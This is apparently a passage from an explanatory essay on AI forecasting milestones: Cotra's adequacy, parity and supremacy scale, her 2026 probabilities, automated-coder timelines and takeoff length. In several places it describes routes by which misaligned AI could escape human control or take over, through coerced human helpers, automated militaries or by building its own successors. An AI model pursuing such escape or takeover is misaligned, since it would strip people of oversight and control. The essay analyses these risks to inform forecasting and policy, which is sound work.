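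Lee makes a good case against reaching full self-sufficiency in ten years with robots alone, but much less of it bears on takeover. He agrees that AI could in theory run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace those people cheaply. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it, which is a prediction about politics. Worn-out motors in robot elbows would delay self-sufficient AI without delaying that kind of takeover, so a late date for self-sufficiency, like a late growth timeline, may come from beliefs that have little to do with the danger of takeover.

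As a partial remedy, Cotra proposed counting the people AI still needs. She guessed that tens of millions now keep the AI population going, and she wanted someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it falls. Once it reaches thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover. She thought these weaker milestones would matter more for policy than complete self-sufficiency, and a falling count would give forecasters a trend to extrapolate.

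### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter, Cotra offered a general way to measure how far machines have replaced people in a sector. It asks how much output would fall if all the people left:

- **Adequacy** is the point at which machines alone could first produce anything at all, however badly.
- **Parity** is the point at which removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people.
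- **Supremacy** is the point at which removing the people would speed the work up, as it now would in chess.

Farming has not reached adequacy. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors, but they would fall to zero without people, because nobody would be there to operate the tractors.

Suppose an AI company makes 100 units of research progress a year. At adequacy, it might make one unit without its staff. At parity, it might make 21 units without its staff and 20 without its AI. At supremacy, it would make 101 without its staff. Cotra doubted that AI had reached adequacy in AI research and thought teams of AI agents left alone would get stuck within weeks. But she wasn't sure, and she pointed out that nobody would notice adequacy when it came, because no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it.

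She expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. If these milestones are two, four and five years away, the last is 2.5 times as far away as the first, although all three describe AI taking over AI research. This illustrates her point that a change of definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast" when timelines are only a few years long. Two people who name 2028 and 2031 may just be using different definitions.

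The same scale, applied to AI production (everything from chip factories to power plants), gives three later milestones. Cotra thinks AI that emerged from automated research would learn physical skills quickly, and that the remaining work would mostly be installing it widely and building enough robots. By the time production reached supremacy, every country would depend on an automated military, and AI could trivially take over if it wanted to. She places this milestone well after the first barely self-sufficient AI, so a forecast of it would come much too late to serve as a warning.

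A speed-up in research does not show how near parity is. In November, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to explain METR's finding that the company's progress had roughly doubled. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding those algorithms, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra put the speed-up in labour at about tenfold, with a wide margin for error.

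If people do ten times as much work with AI as without it, removing the AI leaves a tenth of the work. The AI therefore reaches parity once it can do more than a tenth of the combined work alone. A company could pass parity with systems that would be hopeless researchers by themselves, and the more AI helps people, the lower the threshold becomes. Cotra described her own threshold for full automation, which is that AI alone keeps at least 75% of the pace, as somewhat better than parity, but with a tenfold speed-up parity requires only just over 10%.

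### Cotra's odds for the end of 2026

On January 14, 2026, Cotra gave probabilities for four extreme events by the end of the year. Planned Obsolescence has her definitions.

| Event by December 31, 2026 | What would count | Her probability |
|---|---|---|
| Near-full automation of AI research | The leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25% | 10% |
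| AI better than top experts | One system achieves ambitious long-term goals in any field better than that field's leading expert, at similar cost and speed | 5% |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI systems and their infrastructure could survive and keep multiplying if all humans died | 2.5% |
| Unrecoverable loss of control | A population of AI systems runs under no person's or organisation's control and could withstand a highly coordinated effort by the US military to destroy or recapture it | 0.5% |

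The main way she saw all four happening was for AI research to become automated around the middle of the year and set off an intelligence explosion. If each event happened only after the one above it in the table, her numbers would imply a 50% chance of expert-beating AI given automated research, a 50% chance of self-sufficiency given expert-beating AI, and a 20% chance of lost control given self-sufficiency. Multiplying these gives a 5% chance that automated research would lead to a loss of control before the year ended. That chance is low partly because only months would remain, and partly because the AI would also have to be misaligned and intent on escaping.

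Her 0.5% estimate is not for the point of no return. Her definition of loss of control would exclude Kokotajlo's confined superhuman agent, though he thinks the outcome would already be settled by then.

Cotra's forecasts for 2025 had been too high on most benchmarks and much too low on AI companies' revenue. Her forecasts for 2026 were too low on abilities. She had expected the top score on Epoch AI's index to reach 169 by the end of the year, and Claude Fable 5.2 beat that in November. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she already considered her software forecasts much too conservative. She had guessed that by December the best model would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours, and she now expected that figure to be more than 100 hours. In November she wrote that if the speed-up at Anthropic became self-reinforcing, a naive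 extrapolation pointed to superintelligence within a year. Her odds for the same four events in 2027 would presumably be much higher.

### Automated coders and AI researchers

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that the leading AI company would keep over its human software engineers if it could use only one of them for coding. In Cotra's terms, this is parity in a single kind of work.

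The group's first model relied on METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete. The weakness of that method is that nobody knows what task length corresponds to replacing every engineer. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. They assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at which AI becomes an automated coder and *d* is the doubling time, the wait is

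*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2, the target at 20 and the doubling time at five months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. The date depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 in an April survey. An uplift of 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and an uplift of 4 moves it to September 2027. Raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than four months.

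Each forecaster then combined several methods with their own judgement. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, had already moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. All three gave the milestone a 10% chance by mid-2027, but Kokotajlo's forecast reached 90% in April 2030 and Lifland's in October 2070. These dates assume that developers go as fast as they technically can, so a pause or new regulation would push the dates back.

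In November the group turned to a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company has one when it would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of AI being able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. An AI that outdoes the best researchers can presumably write code, so the August medians for an automated coder are probably out of date.

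METR's report was the main reason for the change. Under the group's most aggressive model, an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one the group inferred from the report had less than a 4% chance. Such a large surprise is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model, especially as outsiders can't see the redacted evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the people raising the alarm form a small circle, and that Cotra and Christiano are married. Several of them shortened their forecasts after the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

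Naam objected in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks on real work than these forecasts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, the company METR studied. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The milestones are defined by reference to the leading company, so outsiders may also struggle to tell when it has reached one.

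Automated AI research matters for risk because it is the first step in the fastest route to a loss of control that Kokotajlo lists. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align an AI that can do this research, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. If Erdil is right that research also needs far more chips and real-world data, automating it might not cause an intelligence explosion. The automation milestone also does not measure gradual loss of control.

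### The length of takeoff

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their 2020 economic value, and AI that could readily do 100%. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably hand the task to AI within about a year if they made it a priority. Like Cotra's definition of transformative AI, this measure excludes most of the adoption lag. Davidson's median estimate of takeoff length was about three years.

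Davidson's estimate is a duration, so it can't replace a timeline, but it could tell people how long they have once AI passes the 20% starting point. That point is hard to identify. On Korinek and colleagues' figures for mid-2026, AI could affect about 23% of cognitive work, if none of the work it could affect was physical. But that includes tasks where AI only helps a person, and Davidson's measure requires AI to do the task. If helping counted, takeoff would have begun by mid-2026, and his median would put AI that can do all cognitive tasks in about 2029. If it didn't, takeoff might not have begun. AI also learns different tasks at different times, and people could lose control at any point between 20% and 100%.

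### Comparing the targets

The table below rates five targets on four tests. The ratings are judgements and depend on which route to a loss of control a forecaster fears most. Self-sufficient AI rates well if that fear is extinction, but poorly if it is a coup carried out through human supporters. Automated AI research gives the most useful warning if takeoff is fast and matters less if institutions decline slowly. Growth under full use, self-sufficient AI and automated research all depend on experiments that nobody will run, such as firing every engineer, so forecasters would need a panel of judges or an agreed proxy to decide whether each target had been met.

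| Target | Closeness to the danger | Clarity of resolution | Warning time before harm | Exposure to unrelated economic causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realised growth, such as Barnett's 30% year | Low, since growth could surge while people keep control or stay normal while they lose it | High, because agencies publish the figures | Probably none before a sudden takeover, perhaps some before a gradual one | High, including housing, consumer demand, adoption and price indexes |
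| Growth under full use, Cotra's transformative AI | Medium | Low, because nobody can observe full use | Possibly years, but none if a few costly systems seize power | Medium, since bottlenecks and demand remain after the adoption lag is gone |
| Point of no return | Highest, by definition | Lowest, because it depends on what would happen if people tried to regain control | None once it passes, so the forecast itself has to give the warning | Low |
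| Self-sufficient AI | High for deliberate extinction, lower for takeover | Medium to low, though the number of people AI still needs could be tracked | Possibly none, since takeover could come first | Medium, through the cost, repair and supply of robots |
| Automated AI research | Medium to high if takeoff is fast, lower if it is slow | Medium with an exact threshold, but companies hold the evidence | Months to a few years if takeoff is fast | Low, mainly funding and the supply of chips |
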